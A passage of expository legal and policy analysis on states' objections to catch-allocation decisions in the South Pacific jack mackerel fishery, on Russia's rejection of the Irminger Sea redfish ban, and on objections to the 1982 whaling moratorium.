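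French officials inspected the ship in Papeete, Tahiti, on 24 January 2010. They found no fishing gear on board and no cable on the fishing winch, and all the factory equipment was new. The captain considered himself the master of a fishing vessel and expected to begin experimental fishing soon. Yet Russia later reported a catch of 596 tonnes for December 2009. Allen and Mansfield note that position records supplied by Russia showed the *Lafayette* near Micronesia in the last days of that month, on the opposite side of the Pacific from the fishery.

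A sketch the French officials obtained suggested that the *Lafayette* would work as a pair trawler, towing a net together with a second ship. But Russia's own report for 2010 showed that no other Russian fishing vessel was in the area that year. Spanish inspectors examined the *Lafayette* in Las Palmas in December 2011 and concluded in their technical report that it was highly unlikely the ship could ever have worked effectively as a pair trawler.

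Peru supplied the most damaging figures in June 2011, when it reported that four of its vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes of fish to the *Lafayette* during 2010. That was about three-quarters of the catch Russia claimed, and consistent with the 40,516 tonnes Peru had reported as its own. If the Commission had accepted both reports, both states would probably have received quota for the same fish. The origin of the other 10,040 tonnes Russia claimed remained unknown.

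Russia replied that the *Lafayette* held valid certificates as a fishing vessel and passed its annual surveys. It said it could not fully investigate a private company without an inspection report signed by both sides, and that it had not authorised the ship to fish in the area in 2011. It did not supply the records of individual hauls that other governments wanted. In March 2012 the secretariat removed the Russian catch from its tables until these records arrived.

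At the hearing, a Russian representative explained that Russian law assigns a quota to a particular vessel, and that a vessel which cannot fill its quota may pay others to help. The representative thus came close to conceding that other boats had caught the fish. Chinese Taipei (2013), as Taiwan is called in the Commission, had asked the panel to decide whether fish on board a processing ship count as the catch of that ship's flag state. The panel noted that Chile and Russia agreed that the 2013 limits applied only to fish that a vessel took directly from the sea.

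### Russia's objection

Russia told the Auckland meeting that it could not support the decision, and on 19 April 2013 it objected to the shares. Its letter set a Russian limit of 19,944 tonnes. Russia had added its claimed 41,315 tonnes to the other states' catches for 2010, calculated its share of the total as 5.54 per cent, and applied that percentage to the 360,000 tonnes. This method gave Russia nearly half a tonne of quota in 2013 for each tonne it reported for 2010. If Russia had counted only the 10,040 tonnes that did not come from Peruvian vessels, its limit would have been about 5,000 tonnes.

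Russia then argued that the members should not have relied on 2010 at all. It said that using a single year penalised any state that happened not to be fishing then, and that voluntary restrictions had held catches down. Russia wanted the Commission to apply the criteria in Article 21 instead. By its own count, it had caught almost 11 million tonnes of jack mackerel on the high seas of the region, about four times as much as Chile. It also claimed 563 research expeditions at a total cost of 5.63 billion dollars. That is exactly 10 million dollars per expedition, so the cost looks like a rough estimate.

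In a written reply to New Zealand, the Russian Federation (2013) added that other states had also left gaps in their data without losing their shares. It denied that the Commission could check figures that states had submitted before the convention entered into force.

Chile, the EU and New Zealand defended the decision, arguing that the members had excluded an unreliable figure and that Russia would have received a share if it had supplied proper records. Chile also argued that Russia had contradicted itself by using 2010 to calculate its own limit and then rejecting 2010 as a basis for everyone's. Mansfield said that the members had wanted an urgent cut for one year, not a permanent division of the stock, and had stated in the measure that it set no precedent for future shares.

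### What the panel decided

Russia appointed Kamil Bekyashev to the panel and Mansfield appointed Valeria Carvajal. The two sides agreed on Bernard Oxman as chair, although, according to SPRFMO's *Establishment of Review Panel* (2013), New Zealand had nominated him to the list of experts. The panel heard the case in The Hague on 1 July and issued its findings on 5 July, the last day allowed. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings* (2013) describes the case as the first of its kind under the convention.

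#### Discrimination without illegality

The Review Panel (2013) rejected Chile's procedural complaints. It found that Russia had objected in the proper form and was free to make inconsistent arguments. The panel also accepted that the members had needed to act urgently, and that a full division of the stock under Article 21 would have disrupted the effort to save it.

The review panel nevertheless found that giving Russia no share of the catch was unjustifiable discrimination. It thought the result was unplanned and came from combining two decisions, to use the catches of 2010 and to leave out those of the *Lafayette*. Each might be reasonable by itself, but nobody had given a convincing reason for excluding Russia altogether. Russia had a long history in the fishery and had taken part in all the negotiations. The same measure gave it an allowance of vessel tonnage but no catch. Its missing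 share was also a potential windfall for the other fleets, some of which might have entered the fishery only after the negotiations had begun.

The panel said it could not determine the origin of the part of Russia's claimed catch that did not come from Peruvian vessels, and it did not find that Russia had caught those fish. Russia won this point because of its history and its role in the negotiations rather than its catch data.

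The panel also found that the measure was consistent with the convention and the law of the sea. This is hard to reconcile with its finding of discrimination, because Article 119 of the Law of the Sea Convention, on which Russia had relied, forbids such discrimination. The panel explained briefly that the South Pacific convention treats discrimination and illegality as alternative grounds for objection, with different consequences. A finding of illegality would have forced the Commission to meet again and reconsider a limit that its members had barely managed to agree on, whereas the finding of discrimination left the measure in force for everyone else.

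#### The test of equivalence

New Zealand argued that no Russian catch could be equivalent to the measure, because any tonne for Russia would either raise the total above 360,000 tonnes or reduce what was left for the others. On this view, a state with no share could object, but the only alternative it could lawfully adopt would be to catch nothing. The Review Panel acknowledged the practical difficulty but did not accept the conclusion, holding that the right to object also applies to decisions on shares.

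To address the difficulty, Russia had promised to stop fishing as soon as all fleets together had caught 360,000 tonnes, even if it had not used up its own 19,944 tonnes. The panel thought that this largely removed the danger to the stock, but not to the other members. Chile told the hearing that it was only days from reaching its limit. If Russia then began to fish, its catch would come out of what remained for the smaller fleets, which had planned their season around the agreed shares.

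The panel therefore required an equivalent measure to respect the other members' shares as well as the total. Russia's alternative failed this test. The EU had attached a similar promise to its own halibut quota in 1995, and that quota would have failed for the same reason.

#### The substitute

The panel recommended two conditions in place of the 19,944 tonnes. Russia could let its vessels fish only once it had concluded, from the catches SPRFMO reported, that the total catch for 2013 was unlikely to reach 360,000 tonnes. The vessels would have to stop if the catch did reach that figure.

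This gave Russia a right only to whatever the others left, even though it had won the argument about discrimination. If the others' catches were heading for 345,000 tonnes by the end of the year, Russia could take up to 15,000 tonnes. If they were going to use their full limits, it could take nothing, so its guaranteed share was still zero.

The test was manageable partly because Russia accepted the total catch limit, so the panel only had to keep Russian vessels from taking fish that belonged to others. If Russia had objected that the total was too low, the panel would have had to decide what was equivalent to that total, even though the purpose of the objection would have been to catch more.

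### Carvajal's separate opinion

In *Separate Opinion of Sra. Valeria Carvajal*, Carvajal (2013), one of the three panel members, disagreed with the main finding that the measure had discriminated against Russia. She still supported the substitute measure, which Annex II allows a panel to recommend only if it finds discrimination. Without that finding, the panel could have accepted Russia's alternative or told Russia to apply the original measure, but it could not have written a substitute of its own. Carvajal wanted something that could promptly replace Russia's own limit, so she "reluctantly refrained" from asking for a separate vote on discrimination.

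Her opinion weakens the finding as a precedent, because at least one member accepted it in order to reach the remedy. It also exposes a fault in Annex II. A panel that considers an objection unfounded but sees a reasonable compromise has to call the measure discriminatory before it can propose that compromise.

Carvajal also read the substitute more strictly than its wording suggests. The text required Russia only to conclude that the total was "likely" to remain unfilled, but she understood it to mean that Russia must first make sure that members with unused quota would not use it. The difference could have mattered late in the season, because the panel let Russia make this judgment without anyone else's approval.

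### Russia's acceptance and how scholars judged the case

Russia could have asked for an extraordinary meeting or started dispute proceedings, and its fleet would have been exempt from both the measure and the substitute while the proceedings lasted. It did neither. SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013), a notice dated 7 August, reports that Russia had confirmed in writing that it would follow the panel's recommendations, less than four months after its objection. Canada and the EU also settled their halibut dispute quickly, but only after Canada had arrested a ship.

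Russia probably lost little by complying. It had claimed less than 6 per cent of the total, and five months of the year remained in which to use the catch. It gave up a quota that rested on doubtful figures and kept a formal finding of discrimination, which it could cite when the members next discussed shares. A state with a large fleet already at sea would have had more reason to keep the case going.

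In *Implementing Article 28 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement* (2016), the legal scholar Andrew Serdy judged the review positive overall but identified several possible flaws. The most serious is that if a panel applies the requirement of equivalence strictly, the objector may find the replacement just as unacceptable as the original measure. New Zealand's reading of the requirement would have led to this result. The panel only partly avoided it, since Russia could still have ended the year with no fish.

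If the panel had applied a looser test and approved the 19,944 tonnes, any member unhappy with its share could have set itself a larger one, promised to stop when the total was reached, and raced the others for the fish. The panel's stricter test protects the members that accepted the measure but gives a wronged objector very little. That is probably the right choice for a badly depleted stock, but it would be harder to defend if members used the same shares year after year.

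Serdy also warned that states have an incentive to overreport their catch when they expect an allocation. The panel did little to remove this incentive, because it did not penalise Russia for submitting a disputed figure, although the figure earned Russia no quota. Serdy also doubted one interpretation of a central provision of the convention.

The panel's findings do not formally bind later panels, whose members the parties choose for each case. Later panels have had opportunities to revisit the same questions, as SPRFMO's *Article 17* lists further objections from Ecuador in 2018 and Russia in 2023.

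## Later South Pacific objections: Ecuador in 2018, Russia and China in 2023

Russia's first objection concerned a badly depleted stock of jack mackerel, but the stock was recovering by the time of the next two disputes. SPRFMO's members raised the catch limit across the stock's range from 438,000 tonnes in 2013 to 576,000 in 2018 and 1,080,000 in 2023. In both later disputes, the members had offered the objecting state more fish than the year before, but less than it wanted.

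The members set two catch totals each year. The larger is a recommendation and covers the whole range of the stock. The smaller is binding and covers the high seas and the waters of any coastal state that agrees to include them. Chile has agreed every year since 2013, and Ecuador agreed from 2020 to 2023. Peru had not agreed by 2023, so the gap between the two totals mainly allows for fishing in Peruvian waters.

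### Ecuador's request for a larger share

In February 2018 the members voted 13 to 1 to keep Ecuador's share at 0.2391 per cent of the larger total, or 1,377 tonnes. Ecuador had asked for 6,500 tonnes, the least it calculated would cover the cost of running one second-hand vessel. It objected on 28 March, claiming the decision was discriminatory and illegal. It argued that the members had considered only past catches, which shut out a developing coastal state with no history of fishing jack mackerel on the high seas. An earthquake in 2016 had also kept it away from the 2017 meeting, where the other members fixed the percentages until 2021.

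Ecuador estimated that even if the total grew by about 17 per cent a year, its share would take some 25 years to reach 6,500 tonnes. With compound growth, it would take about ten years. Ecuador had also transferred its entire quota to Chile every year since 2015, and did so again 26 days before it objected. It said the transfers showed that the quota was too small to use.

Peru and Chile wanted the 2018 Review Panel to dismiss Ecuador's objection as late, because Ecuador had not objected to the percentages in 2017. The panel disagreed because members can amend a multi-year division at any meeting, so a refusal to amend it is a new decision that a member can object to. This ruling protects a state that missed the original negotiation, but it also lets members challenge a five-year agreement every year.

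### The "wide margin of discretion"

The panel then had to decide how far it could second-guess the members' division of the catch. The Fish Stocks Agreement and the South Pacific convention both list factors to consider, including the interests of developing states, but neither ranks or weights them. Many divisions could therefore be lawful. The panel concluded that the Commission has a "wide margin of discretion", and that a state calling a division illegal must produce "compelling evidence".

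The panel limited this discretion by saying that a division based on only one of the convention's ten criteria could be illegal. Ecuador's argument on this point failed because the members had first given it a quota of 1,100 tonnes in 2015, although it had caught nothing on the high seas.

The panel did not find discrimination either. The members had considered Ecuador's requests in 2017 and 2018 although both arrived late, and many of the other states with quotas were developing countries too. Keeping Ecuador's share very small for much longer without good reason might become discriminatory, but the panel thought it was too early to say so.

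As its alternative measure, Ecuador proposed to take the extra 5,123 tonnes from the gap between the two totals, which was 58,418 tonnes that year. Ecuador called this gap a reserve that nobody was using. The panel found that the members had set it aside for fishing in Peru's and Ecuador's own waters, and that some had accepted the overall deal because of the size of the gap. The alternative was not equivalent to the measure it would have replaced, because the catch could exceed the larger total if Ecuador took more on the high seas and the coastal fleets did not take less.

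Like its predecessor in 2013, the panel rejected several governments' argument that a panel could never recommend anything that affected other members' shares. It also suggested ways to help Ecuador, such as giving members with tiny quotas first refusal when others transfer theirs.

Ecuador lost on every point except timeliness. Two years later, in 2020, it agreed to apply the measure in its own waters, and the members raised its share to 1.2638 per cent, or about 8,600 tonnes. No other member's percentage fell, so the increase came out of the gap between the totals, much as Ecuador had proposed, except that the binding limit now covered Ecuador's waters as well. Ecuador caught little under the larger quota. In 2022 it transferred all but 200 of its 11,374 tonnes and caught five tonnes.

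### The new division of 2023

Chile caught far more jack mackerel than its share allowed, and covered the difference with other members' quotas. In 2022 eight members transferred 150,218 tonnes to Chile. Russia, the only other member with a quota, transferred nothing. Chile wanted a larger share, and Belize, the Cook Islands and Panama wanted their first quotas.

The members met in Manta, Ecuador, from 13 to 17 February 2023. South Korea had proposed keeping the existing percentage shares for a year while members worked out a framework for dividing the stock. Russia and two other members argued that the fish for Chile and the newcomers should come only from members willing to give it up. Many of the others replied that every member would then have a reason to refuse and let someone else give up fish instead.

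The chairperson eventually put a compromise to the vote. It raised the larger total by 20 per cent to 1,080,000 tonnes, although the scientists had recommended a precautionary 15 per cent. Chile's share rose from 64.5638 to 66.3665 per cent, and each newcomer received 1,100 tonnes. Every other member's share shrank by about 7.91 per cent of its previous size. The new percentages were to last until 2032. The measure needed twelve of the sixteen votes cast and received thirteen, with China, Peru and Russia voting against it.

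No member lost any tonnage. Russia's share fell from 3.2825 to 3.0230 per cent, but its limit rose from 29,543 tonnes to 32,649 because the total catch limit grew faster than the share shrank. If the total had stayed at 900,000 tonnes, the new share would have given Russia 27,207 tonnes, slightly more than the 27,043 its vessels had caught in 2022.

### What Russia claimed

Russia objected on 10 April. It applied its old percentage to the new total and set itself a limit of 35,452 tonnes, which was 2,803 more than the members had given it. By itself this would have raised the binding total of 981,833 tonnes by less than 0.3 per cent. But eight other members could have made the same calculation:

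| | Limit for 2023 (tonnes) | Limit at the old share (tonnes) | Difference (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 63,136 | 68,555 | 5,419 |
| European Union | 60,758 | 65,973 | 5,215 |
| Vanuatu | 46,487 | 50,477 | 3,990 |
| Russia | 32,649 | 35,452 | 2,803 |
| Peru (high seas) | 20,175 | 21,907 | 1,732 |
| South Korea | 12,753 | 13,848 | 1,095 |
| Ecuador | 12,570 | 13,649 | 1,079 |
| Faroe Islands | 11,027 | 11,974 | 947 |
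| Cuba | 2,219 | 2,409 | 190 |
| Together | 261,774 | 284,244 | 22,470 |

If all nine had done as Russia did, both totals would have risen by about 2 per cent, the binding one to 1,004,303 tonnes and the larger one to 1,102,470. The growing stock could probably have withstood that for a year. The damage to the members' agreement would have been greater, because Chile and the newcomers would have kept their gains while nobody gave up anything to offset them.

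In its letter, Russia also complained that its share had earlier been cut, from 3.6829 to 3.2825 per cent in 2017. This comparison is misleading because the first figure is Russia's 15,100 tonnes as a percentage of the binding total for 2016, while the second is a percentage of the larger total. Measured against the larger total, Russia's share was about 3.28 per cent in both years.

### China's objection and withdrawal

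China objected to its own share on 20 April. Under the convention, a single panel hears objections made on the same grounds, so Russia and China agreed to a panel of five. China withdrew on 2 June, three and a half weeks before the hearing, but still had to pay part of the costs up to that point. The panel continued with three members.

China had less immediate need of the fish than Russia did. In 2022 it transferred 45,000 of its 57,129 tonnes to Chile and caught none of the rest. Its old share would still have given it another 5,419 tonnes to fish or transfer in 2023. Peru, the third state to vote against the measure, did not object but argued before the panel that the new division discriminated against Peru as well.

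### Why a share can be cut without consent

Russia argued that the members could not reduce its share without its agreement. The 2017 percentages had come from a consensus, and Russia thought only another consensus could change them.

The 2023 Review Panel found no basis for this in the convention, which allows a vote when consensus fails. It also pointed out that requiring consent would freeze the existing division and keep newcomers out, because one member's percentage can normally rise only if another's falls. A member that loses such a vote can object, but it cannot prevent the decision. The panel added that there may still be good reasons to seek consensus first.

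Russia's other legal argument was that Chile was using fish caught with other members' quotas to justify a larger share, although the measures stated that quota transfers were "without prejudice" to later decisions on shares. The panel replied that the convention itself requires members to consider past catches, and that a clause in an annual measure cannot override it. The European Union had argued that the members stayed within their discretion and that Russia lacked the compelling evidence it needed. The panel agreed on the first point. It thought that large catches in Chilean waters and small ones on the high seas might even indicate where the fish now lived.

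Under the ruling on transfers, a state that lends its quota to a neighbour helps build up the neighbour's catch record and may lose part of its own share in later years. It is safer for the state to leave the fish uncaught or send a ship to catch them.

### A finding of procedural discrimination

The panel then concluded that Russia had not shown that the division itself was discriminatory, because every reduced share was cut by the same proportion. A uniform cut can still be unfair if it ignores a relevant difference between members, and here some fished their quotas while others transferred them. The panel could not assess whether the cut was fair, because the members had not explained why they chose it or how it related to the convention's criteria.

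The panel thought this showed a fault in the procedure. Only six members with quotas had made significant catches between 2017 and 2022, and three of them voted against the measure. The members had negotiated for five days over percentages meant to last ten years. The panel knew of no consultations on shares before the meeting, and noted that South Korea had proposed a much longer process. It concluded that the members had paid too little attention to ideas and proposals that mattered to Russia and similarly placed members. It found that the hurried process had resulted in "unjustifiable procedural discrimination with respect to Russia's allocation interests".

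This finding was generous to Russia. Chile had said in January 2022 that it wanted a larger share, and the heads of delegation had agreed that September to a working group on the percentages. The 2018 panel had said that procedural discrimination would require something like clearly inconsistent treatment of similarly placed members. In 2023 everyone went through the same rushed talks, and three of the six active fishing members (Chile, the EU and South Korea) supported the result. The evidence shows a poor process more clearly than it shows discrimination. The finding still gives members a useful incentive to record their reasons, because a panel can defer only to reasoning it can see.

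The formal findings, which do not mention procedure, state that the decision "unjustifiably discriminates in form or in fact against Russia" but is consistent with the convention and other relevant law. The measure therefore stayed in force for everyone else, as in 2013.

### The limit of 33,974 tonnes

The panel applied the same test of equivalence as in 2013 and concluded that Russia's 35,452 tonnes posed too great a risk to the total catch limit and to the other members' quotas.

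The panel found that Russia's measure would be equivalent with one change, a 2023 limit of no more than 33,974 tonnes, 15 per cent above Russia's 2022 limit. The panel took the 15 per cent from the rule that normally caps the annual change in the total that scientists recommend. That rule does not govern how the total is divided among states, so the choice looks like a compromise. It gave Russia 1,325 tonnes more than the members had given it, a little under half of the extra it had claimed.

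The new limit does not strictly meet the panel's own test, because the catch would have exceeded the binding total by about 0.13 per cent if every member had caught its full quota and Russia had caught 33,974 tonnes. The panel considered this unlikely because Russia often left some of its quota uncaught. It also held that both totals remained binding on Russia. The EU had asked for conditions like those of 2013, when Russia could fish only if the others were unlikely to use up the total. The panel instead gave Russia a fixed amount that did not depend on what others left.

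The remedy also does little to correct the fault the panel found. Russia received extra fish for one year, but the ten-year percentages set in the hurried talks stayed in place. China and Peru had opposed the same cut but received nothing, because neither had an objection before the panel. A member that wants to contest its share for 2024 or later must object again or persuade the others to change the division.

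### A decision after 134 days

The main dates come from the findings and from the case record in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel established under the Convention on the Conservation and Management*:

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Last day of the meeting that adopted the measure | 0 |
| 10 April | Russia objects | 52 |
| 17 May | The panel is in place | 89 |
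| 26 June | Hearing in The Hague | 129 |
| 1 July | Findings | 134 |

The panel took the full 45 days it was allowed. It met the deadline even though one of its members resigned, China withdrew, and Russia asked to move the hearing to 3 July, which would have been too late. Russia then had 60 days to respond, until the end of August.

A delay of 134 days is long for a limit that covers one calendar year. When the panel ruled, half the year had passed and the fleets had caught about 67 per cent of the larger total. The delay mattered little in this case because fishing on the high seas had barely begun, with only 3,340 tonnes caught there by April. Chile's fleet had taken 485,560 tonnes in its own waters by then. If Chile had been the objector, it could have caught most of its fish before the panel met.

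### Whether review explains the restraint

The three cases involved modest amounts of fish, and the amounts became smaller:

| | Russia, 2013 | Ecuador, 2018 | Russia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit under the measure (tonnes) | None | 1,377 | 32,649 |
| Limit the objector wanted (tonnes) | 19,944 | 6,500 | 35,452 |
| Difference as share of the binding total | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Discrimination found | Yes | No | Yes, in procedure |
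| Alternative equivalent | No | No | With a lower limit |
| Days from end of meeting to findings | 154 | 122 | 134 |

By comparison, the EU's halibut quota of 1995 exceeded its NAFO share by 56 per cent of the total.

All three objectors contested their shares of the catch, but none denied that the stock needed a total catch limit. Russia accepted the total in both of its cases. Ecuador came closest to challenging one, because its proposal would have raised the binding total, but it claimed it would stay within the larger total. The panels therefore never had to judge an objection to a total.

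The review procedure probably accounts for some of this restraint. An objector has to defend its figure within weeks, and a figure that takes fish from other members will fail. Russia's second claim was much easier to defend than its first because it used an agreed percentage and an undisputed total, whereas the first, in 2013, relied on the disputed catch of the *Lafayette*. A fast-growing total can't fully explain the restraint, because no member objected to the jack mackerel measures of 2014 to 2017, even though the larger total rose by only 20,000 tonnes between 2014 and 2016. However, Russia had less reason to object in those years, because the members gave it 13,445 tonnes in 2014 and more in 2015.

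The stock's recovery probably explains more of the restraint after 2017. The larger total more than doubled between 2017 and 2023, so members could shift shares without reducing anyone's tonnage. States still objected in 2018 and 2023, but growth left them with less to gain from objecting. The transfer system also helped, because a member that needed more fish could get tonnage from another member instead of objecting to its own limit. No total has fallen since the convention entered into force, so the review procedure has not yet been tested in a year when every fleet had to cut its catch.

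Reviewing objections also does nothing to limit fishing that the measure does not cover. In 2022 fleets caught 959,028 tonnes across the stock's range, 6.6 per cent above the larger total, although the catch in the area under the binding limit stayed below that limit. Some members complained that Peru's catches had caused such an excess for the fourth year running. Catches outside the binding area, where Peru could fish without objecting, were about 77,500 tonnes more than the members had allowed for. This excess was nearly 28 times the amount in dispute between Russia and the Commission in 2023.

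## Objecting to a complete stop: redfish and commercial whaling

The South Pacific panels could let an objector fish because they expected other members to leave part of the total uncaught. If the total is zero, nothing is left over, and the only measure equivalent to a ban is to stop fishing. Russia has refused such a ban on redfish in the Irminger Sea, between Iceland and Greenland. Four states refused the ban on commercial whaling that the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982.

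### How the redfish declined

Beaked redfish grow slowly and mature late, so a depleted stock needs many years to recover. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) gives governments scientific advice on North Atlantic fish stocks. Since about 2010 it has treated the Irminger Sea redfish as two stocks, one living above a depth of 500 metres and one below it. ICES has advised against any catch from the shallow stock since 2010 and from the deep stock since 2017, according to the Thünen Institute, a German government research body.

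The catch from the deep stock peaked at 138,552 tonnes in 1996, when Iceland took 57,143 tonnes and Russia 36,400. ICES (2024) estimates that the spawning stock fell below its safe limit in 2004 and was at about half that limit by 2010. Fleets from more than a dozen countries had therefore depleted the stock before Russia began setting its own quota in 2011.

The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) was also slow to accept a complete stop. ICES first recommended one for 2007, and the commission's limit that year was 46,000 tonnes. When ICES advised zero again for 2017, the commission allowed 7,500 tonnes from the deep stock. The figures below are in tonnes and come from ICES, except that the last column is the total catch minus Russia's:

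| Year | NEAFC limit, deep stock | Russia's own quota, both stocks | Russian catch, deep stock | Other countries' catch, deep stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 38,000 | 29,480 | 22,364 | 24,969 |
| 2014 | 20,000 | 27,300 | 15,475 | 8,280 |
| 2017 | 7,500 | 27,300 | 24,355 | 5,536 |
| 2019 | 6,000 | 24,900 | 21,964 | 2,439 |
| 2021 | 0 | 24,900 | 21,885 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 24,900 | 17,242 | 0 |
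| 2023 | 0 | 24,900 | 24,253 | 0 |

For 2023, ICES also prints a catch of 24,523 tonnes, apparently because someone transposed two digits.

In 2019 the commission gave Russia 1,242 tonnes of the agreed 6,000-tonne limit, according to *Recommendation 1 : 2019* (2019). Russia set itself a quota twenty times as large. The other members kept to their shares, so the quotas in force totalled 29,658 tonnes, nearly five times the limit.

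### From a low limit to a ban

In November 2019 Iceland proposed a redfish catch limit of zero for the next two years, while the EU and Denmark proposed 5,500 tonnes for 2020. Members rejected both proposals. Quentin (2019), in *No agreement at NEAFC on redfish fishery*, reports that Iceland's government blamed Russia, which had refused to accept the ICES assessment. That explanation is incomplete, because the commission then had five members and could decide by a two-thirds majority, so Russia could not have defeated either proposal unless others voted no or abstained. The members that wanted a lower catch had split over how low it should be.

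Members other than Russia still acted as if they had agreed. Their quotas for 2020 came to 4,362 tonnes, almost exactly what they would have received under the defeated 5,500-tonne proposal.

A year later the commission set the limit for 2021 at zero, according to Fish Focus' *Conservation and enforcement measures agreed for 2021*. In November 2021 it prohibited directed fishing (fishing that targets the species) for both stocks until the end of 2024. The *Recommendation on management measures for the protection of the shallow pelagic redfish* (2022) also closed one area to all fishing, to keep other fleets from catching the deep redfish by accident. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation fixing for 2022 the fishing opportunities* (2021) would put the same closure into EU law.

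Russia rejected the ban and kept its quota of 24,900 tonnes. It did not have to justify its objection or propose an alternative. In 2024 the European Commission described Russia's bottom fishing elsewhere in the region as apparently illegal, but its redfish fishing only as unsustainable. This difference is consistent with Russia not being bound by the redfish ban because it had objected.

The Russian catch decides whether the stock grows or shrinks. ICES expects the spawning stock to grow by 20 per cent between 2025 and 2028 if nobody fishes, and to shrink by 17 per cent if fishing continues at the 2023 rate. A catch of roughly 12,500 tonnes in 2025, rising to 14,400 in 2027, would hold it about level. Even with no fishing, the spawning stock would reach only about 40 per cent of its safe limit by 2028. Russia is therefore being asked to give up a working fishery for a recovery that would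 take much longer than a three-year ban.

### Russia's scientific case

Russian scientists consider the shallow and deep redfish a single stock, and Russia sets one quota for both. ICES took the same view until 2009. In *Окунь-клювач Sebastes mentella моря Ирмингера*, a review from the Murmansk branch of Russia's fisheries research institute, Рольский (2022) examines the evidence on the population's structure and asks whether the current fishing rules are justified.

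The disagreement has some scientific basis. If shallow fish move down and replace the deep fish that trawlers catch, the deep stock can withstand more fishing than ICES assumes. ICES itself lists mixing between the two layers as a source of uncertainty in its survey. But the shallow fish are scarce too. *Shallow pelagic beaked redfish Sebastes mentella* (2024), from Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, describes that stock as below any potential reference point. Even if the two stocks were one, it would still be depleted, so the argument about structure cannot by itself justify a catch of more than 20,000 tonnes.

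Russia also has to show that there are more fish than ICES believes, and the evidence on this is uncertain too. The survey found 154,000 tonnes of deep redfish in 2021 and 423,000 in 2024, over an area of the same size, although only one ship took part in 2021. Scientists have had no new age data since 2013, so they have to assume how many young fish have joined the stock in recent years. ICES raised its estimate of the stock after the 2024 survey, but the spawning stock was still only a third of the safe limit.

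The two sides no longer share a forum for settling the question. ICES suspended all Russian participation on 30 March 2022, and Russia's withdrawal took effect on 9 December 2025, according to Havforskningsinstituttet's *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026* (2026). The dispute began eleven years before the suspension, but Russia now has less reason to accept the result of the new survey planned for 2027.

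### Closing ports to the fleet

In November 2022 the other members of the North-East Atlantic commission agreed to prevent vessels from landing Irminger Sea redfish or transferring it to other ships in their waters. Russia opposed the measure because it further restricted Russian fishing, according to the Russian fisheries institute's statement *The 41st annual session of NEAFC has completed its work* (VNIRO, 2022). The Russian catch then rose by about 40 per cent, from 17,242 tonnes in 2022 to more than 24,000 in 2023.

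The redfish also swim into NAFO's area, further west. When NAFO's catch limit is zero, its *Control measures for shallow and deep pelagic beaked redfish* (2024) requires members, "as appropriate", to refuse port services to vessels carrying redfish from a directed fishery in that area. Ships in distress are exempt.

The North-East Atlantic commission renewed its ban in November 2024 for another three years. The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries face significant challenges in conservation and control* (2024) conceded that the port measures had not been restrictive so far. The EU's earlier rules applied to ships with redfish on board, so a ship could unload elsewhere and then call at an EU port. The EU therefore wrote its January 2025 rules to cover any vessel that has fished for these stocks. Such a vessel may not land any catch in EU ports or fish in EU waters, and EU vessels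 may not refuel it or take fish from it. Campbell, the secretary of the North-East Atlantic commission, sent these rules to the other members in *Management measures taken by the European Union* (2025).

The new rules have little effect on a ship that can refuel at sea and land its fish in Russia. They put more pressure on one that also catches other species and wants to sell them in Europe. The EU urged the other members to close their ports and waters too. A year later, at the fisheries commission's November 2025 meeting, the European Commission (2025) complained that nobody supported banning transfers between ships at sea. ICES assumed a Russian catch of 20,000 tonnes for 2024, before the stricter EU rules began, so its figures do not yet show whether those rules work. The Brussels Times reported that in August 2026 the members used similar restrictions against Russian mackerel fishing.

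### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty and needs a three-quarters majority to change them. On 23 July 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to reduce every commercial limit to zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. This moratorium did not cover subsistence hunting by indigenous communities or research whaling, for which each government issues its own permits.

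The members promised a full assessment of the stocks by 1990, after which they would consider new limits. But they gave the moratorium no end date, so it continues until three-quarters of those voting agree to change it.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium within the 90 days allowed. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had voted against the moratorium but did not object. Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote not to object.

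#### How the United States moved Japan

Japan had a large fleet fishing off Alaska, inside the American 200-mile zone. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 required the American government to cut a country's fishing quota in that zone by at least half once it certified that the country's citizens were undermining the whaling treaty. An older law, the Pelly Amendment, allowed the president to ban fish imports from the same country.

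In November 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the United States agreed not to certify it. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required the American government to certify Japan. The US Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in June 1986, and the following month Japan gave notice that it was withdrawing its objection. The withdrawal took effect in stages during 1987 and 1988.

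The threat worked because the fish were worth more to Japan than the whales, but it could not work for long. The United States was already reserving its waters for American boats, and by the end of the 1980s Japan had no quota left there.

American pressure ended Japan's objection but did not stop its whaling. Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in the 1987/88 season and sold the meat. It took 273 minke whales that season and more than 850 in 2005/06. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme then under way did not qualify as scientific research under the treaty. Japan stopped for one season, then returned with a smaller programme.

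#### Norway, Iceland and Japan's departure

Norway kept its objection but suspended commercial whaling after the 1987 season. It resumed in 1993, when its whalers took 157 minke whales commercially. The United States certified Norway that year, but President Clinton imposed no trade sanctions. The Norwegian catch reached 736 in 2014. Russia inherited the Soviet objection and has kept it too, but has not resumed the commercial whaling that the Soviet fleet stopped in 1987.

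Iceland had given up its chance to object to the moratorium, but it escaped the decision by leaving the IWC and rejoining with a reservation. It left in 1992 and rejoined in October 2002, twenty years after the IWC adopted the moratorium. The members accepted the reservation by one vote, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan could not revive the objection it had withdrawn. In September 2018 the IWC's members voted 41 to 27 against its proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also ended its Antarctic hunt, so its total catch fell from more than 600 whales in its last full year of research whaling to about 300 a year.

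#### How much whaling ended

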